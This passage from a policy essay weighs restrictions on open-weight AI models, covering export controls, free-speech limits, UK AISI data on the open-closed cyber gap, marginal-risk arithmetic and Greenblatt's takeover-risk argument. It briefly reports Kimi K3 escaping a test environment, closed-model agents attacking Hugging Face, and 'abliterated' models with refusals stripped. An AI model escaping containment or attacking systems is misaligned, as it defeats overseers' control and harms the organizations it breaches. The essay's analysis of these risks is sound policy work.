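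Export controls have the same weakness if they come too late. The Commerce Department used one to cut off Claude Fable 5 in June, which worked because Anthropic could switch the model off. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still be useful after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. MacCarthy suggests sites like Hugging Face, where most people get weights, and the rented servers where they run them, since American law can reach both. He compares a ban to laws against guns and child sexual abuse images, which governments enforce even though some people break them. The comparison to images is closer because, like weights, they can be copied in minutes. But even if a ban keeps most people from using a model, it may not stop the few who want to start an epidemic.

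Reviewing weights before publication also raises a constitutional question. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but that any licensing system should include free speech protections either way. American courts are especially suspicious of officials who stop a publication in advance, but with weights, punishing a harmful release afterward does not undo the harm.

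### What one release adds

Someone can accept that published weights are permanent and still think their permanence hardly matters. On this view, regulators should look at marginal risk, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, because if another company is about to publish an equivalent model, the public will soon face the same danger whatever the first company does. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) had already made a similar point in June about Anthropic's restrictions on its best hacking model.

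How soon an equivalent will appear is partly an empirical question, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studied in July in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On 70 short hacking tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. AISI also ran the models in a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in that test as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months before it. So the gap was four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

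These figures cover only hacking, so they can't be used for biology. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI treats those results as weaker evidence because it had few networks to test on. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so they may be slightly closer to the closed models than they appear. But in April 2026 two closed models made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever measured, and the institute does not claim that open models will catch up with those as quickly. Aspen Digital reports that a later British and American test placed Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2 but well below the newest closed models.

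Comparing models only by ability also leaves out price. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. For $1,000, an attacker could run such a task 80 times with Opus 4.5 or about 3,500 times with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An open model that only matches an older closed one may therefore still add to the risk.

The following calculation illustrates what the gap means for a decision to publish. AISI made no such calculation, and all the numbers except the four and seven months are invented. Suppose a company has a model with no published equivalent. If its weights are public, attackers do 1 unit of harm a month until defenders have fixed the weaknesses it can exploit, which takes *D* months from today. If the company publishes now, the total harm is *D*. If it holds back and someone else publishes an equivalent after *g* months, the harm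 is *D* − *g*, or zero if the defenders finish first. Publishing now therefore adds harm equal to the smaller of *g* and *D*.

| Time defenders need | Harm if the weights are public today | Public in 4 months | Public in 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months from today | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 12 months from today | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| 36 months from today | 36 | 32 | 29 |
| 12 months, but they start only once the weights are public | 12 | 12 | 12 |

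Holding back prevents most or all of the harm when defenders need six months, and between 11% and 19% of it when they need three years. In the last row it prevents none, because the same year of harm happens later. AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed models, and the table shows why preparing matters as much as having the time.

The same numbers can be used to calculate how much harm irrevocability itself adds. In the second row, if no rival ever publishes, a permanent release does 12 units of harm. A release that does the same harm each month but that the developer can withdraw after three months does 3, so irrevocability adds 9. If a rival publishes after four months, the total for the withdrawable release rises to 3 + 8 = 11, and the difference falls to 1. If the rival publishes after seven months, that total is 8 and the difference is 4.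 The harm per month is the same throughout, so in both cases the rival's expected release removes more than half of the harm that irrevocability adds.

### Whether someone else will publish

All of this assumes that a rival will publish, which events in China made less certain late in 2026. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the Ministry of Commerce drafted a ban on exporting AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure or government networks. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. Tencent removed hacking functions from its Hy4 model before publishing it, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

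Even a small chance that no rival ever publishes makes a large difference when defenses are slow. Suppose defenders need 36 months, and there is an 80% chance that a rival publishes in five months and a 20% chance that none ever does. Publishing now adds 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 36 = 11.2 units on average, more than twice the 5 units it would add if a rival were certain to publish in five months.

The prediction can also be self-fulfilling. If five companies each publish because they expect one of the others to, all five will have been right, though each might have held back if the rest had. Like the unilateralist's curse, this is a reason to prefer a common rule to separate decisions. In the third row of the table, one company's restraint prevents 4 to 7 units of harm, but a rule that held every company back until the defenses were ready would prevent all 36.

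Such a rule would have to bind companies outside the United States. Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would push the rest of the world toward Chinese models. Amodei agrees that testing would need to be global to work, and he thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because doing so is in its interest too. MacCarthy would add pressure by requiring safety tests for any model sold in the American market. If neither approach succeeds, the main benefit of an American rule is the delay of some months shown in the table.

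Another weakness of marginal risk as a test is that small additions accumulate, as the gpt-oss researchers warned. Suppose ten successive releases each raise the yearly chance of a deadly epidemic by 0.01 percentage points. Every developer can truthfully say that its model added little to what was already available, and reviewers who compare each model with the previous one will approve all ten, even though together they raise the chance by 0.1 points. If the models were hosted, a regulator who noticed the total could have some withdrawn. Published weights can't be withdrawn, so the total falls only when defenses improve.

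A regulator could instead compare each release with a fixed starting point, such as what people could do before any of the ten models came out. But it might then block an eleventh model that made no difference because the earlier releases had already done the damage. The marginal comparison is the right one for judging a single release after the others are out, but the total effect of all the releases matters when setting the rule beforehand.

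### Defenders and researchers

The attack on Hugging Face gave the letter's signatories their best example, because the company had to use open-weight models to investigate when closed ones would not help. Yacine Jernite, its head of machine learning, said the team used GLM-5.2 and contained the attack "very quickly", according to a CNBC report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva as *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*.

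Developers of closed models could instead give defenders a less restricted version, as Anthropic does for a few trusted partners. This would have helped Hugging Face only if the company had been approved before the attack began, and a small hospital or water company may never apply. Such access therefore replaces some of what open weights give defenders, but mostly for organizations large enough to plan ahead.

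Amodei objects that the balance between attackers and defenders differs from field to field. A software company can often fix a flaw within days of learning about it. He worries that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, whereas developing and distributing a defense takes years. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American program for Covid-19 vaccines, as close to the best case. Hugging Face's experience is good evidence about hacking, but not about whether defenders would benefit as much from open biology models.

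Researchers need weights because they can't study what happens inside a model, or retrain it in ways its developer forbids, if they can only send it questions. AISI says that some of its safety research depends on having the weights. Unlike a government institute, a doctoral student usually can't negotiate for access to a closed model.

### Greenblatt's case for tolerating some dangerous releases

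Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks the value of this research could outweigh a great many deaths. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Greenblatt (2025) considers models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He estimates that publishing such models would cause about 100,000 more expected deaths a year than if only closed models with good safeguards had this ability. Most of those expected deaths come from a small chance of a very deadly pandemic. He thinks the yearly chance of a pandemic like Covid-19, which he says killed around 30 million people, would rise by somewhat more than 0.1%.

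A 0.1% annual chance of 30 million deaths is 30,000 expected deaths a year, so the rest of his figure must come from the "somewhat more" and from even worse pandemics. He calls the estimate quite uncertain, and it depends heavily on how many people with some competence want to commit such an attack.

He thinks that would ordinarily be a good reason not to publish. But he is more worried about AI systems that escape human control. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and the expected share of humanity killed by AI at perhaps 20%. Open weights let people outside the big companies do safety research and make the public more aware of what AI can do. He concludes that open-weight models at this level probably prevent more deaths than they cause.

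Greenblatt does not set out the arithmetic, but his numbers imply about 1.6 billion expected deaths, or 20% of 8.2 billion people. To make up for 100,000 deaths, a year of open weights would need to reduce that risk by only one part in 16,000. Someone who expected AI to kill 0.1% of humanity would need a reduction of about 1.2%, which is much harder to believe. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is and whether open weights make it less likely. Greenblatt admits that they might also speed up the development of dangerous systems.

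He doesn't recommend campaigning for such releases, which he describes as "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. He also advises people who share his main worry not to campaign against them. He thinks withholding matters more once a model can significantly speed up AI research (he suggests 1.5 times faster algorithmic progress), can copy itself and survive without human help, or can help design new biological weapons. He was writing about mid-2025 models, and the best models are now far more capable and closer to these thresholds.

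The permanence of a release is a problem for this approach. As with gpt-oss, better retraining could later push a published model past one of his thresholds. The harms may also outlast the benefits, because safety researchers will move on to newer models within a year or two, but an attacker can keep using the old one. If nobody builds better defenses or publishes a stronger model, five years of use would cause 500,000 deaths on his estimate, while most of the research benefit would come at the start.

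Greenblatt supports several ways to reduce the risk. He thinks removing virology from the training data might cut it by a factor of two or three, and strict checks on orders for synthetic DNA could eliminate most of it at this level of capability. He also says open weights would be much less valuable if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models. That seems the most promising compromise for research, because a company can end a researcher's access if something goes wrong.

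### Concentration of power

The effects of withholding weights may be harder to undo than the decision itself. A company can publish next year what it withheld this year, and Congress can repeal a ban. But if only three companies were allowed to offer advanced models, their smaller competitors might close, and repealing the rule would not bring them back. The three companies would also have the money to lobby against repeal. On July 22, more than 200 startups in the Little Tech Association warned the government that restrictions could create a monopoly.

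Open models currently provide real competition. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a congressional report which found that open-weight models handled 60% of American requests on OpenRouter in August, measured by amount of text. Most of those models were Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text. OpenRouter is only one marketplace, and its figures leave out companies that run models on their own machines.

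Higher prices are reversible, but the more serious worry is that whoever controls the best AI could use it to gain political power that nobody can take away. Greenblatt mentions the risk of people using AI to carry out a coup, and thinks greater public awareness would help prevent one. Amodei fears that an authoritarian government could use AI to achieve permanent military superiority. He considers open weights irrelevant to that danger because the most dangerous model may be one a government trains in secret.

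Publishing weights spreads power only to a limited extent, because the largest models need expensive chips. A small company that downloads one may still have to run it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which signed the letter. But a company with its own copy can at least change cloud providers.

Officials therefore risk doing something irreversible whether or not they restrict open weights, much as Sunstein said of environmental precautions. They cannot make publication expire, but they can make a restriction easier to reverse by applying it only to the most capable models and letting it expire after a year or two unless Congress renews it. Amodei says recent industry proposals for testing would exempt the less capable models that startups and universities build.

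### Whether open models get unfair treatment

Some developers think the attention to open weights is misplaced. The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez, believes that AI may soon be very dangerous but considers open-weight models the mildest of the risks. He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a leading company while its staff are testing a new model. The summer's events support his view, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on closed models, as did the systems that broke into other organizations during tests at Anthropic and Meta. Companies also use their most powerful models internally before anyone outside can.

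The letter's signatories similarly want rules "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That standard favors open models partly because harms are harder to demonstrate when no developer can monitor how a model is used. Some cases are still discovered. Ding and Anderson report that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries. Kimi K3 also escaped from a test environment, although it did not break into anyone else's systems. CBS News searched Hugging Face for "abliterated", a term for models whose refusals someone has removed, and found more than 8,000 models.

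Waiting for demonstrated harm is also a poor rule for releasing open-weight models, because by the time harm is proven, the developer can no longer withdraw them.

If MacCarthy is right about the American review program, developers of closed models were the ones treated unfairly in August 2026, because they faced government tests that developers of open models avoided. He and Amodei both want the same tests for everyone. Amodei adds that whether open models carry more risk "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". He is right about what a model can do and how well its safeguards survive tampering, but no test is needed to know that published weights can't be withdrawn. A regulator could therefore give open and closed models the same tests and still require a wider margin of safety before publication. The size of the extra margin would depend on how soon someone else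 is likely to publish an equivalent model and on what defenders could finish before then.
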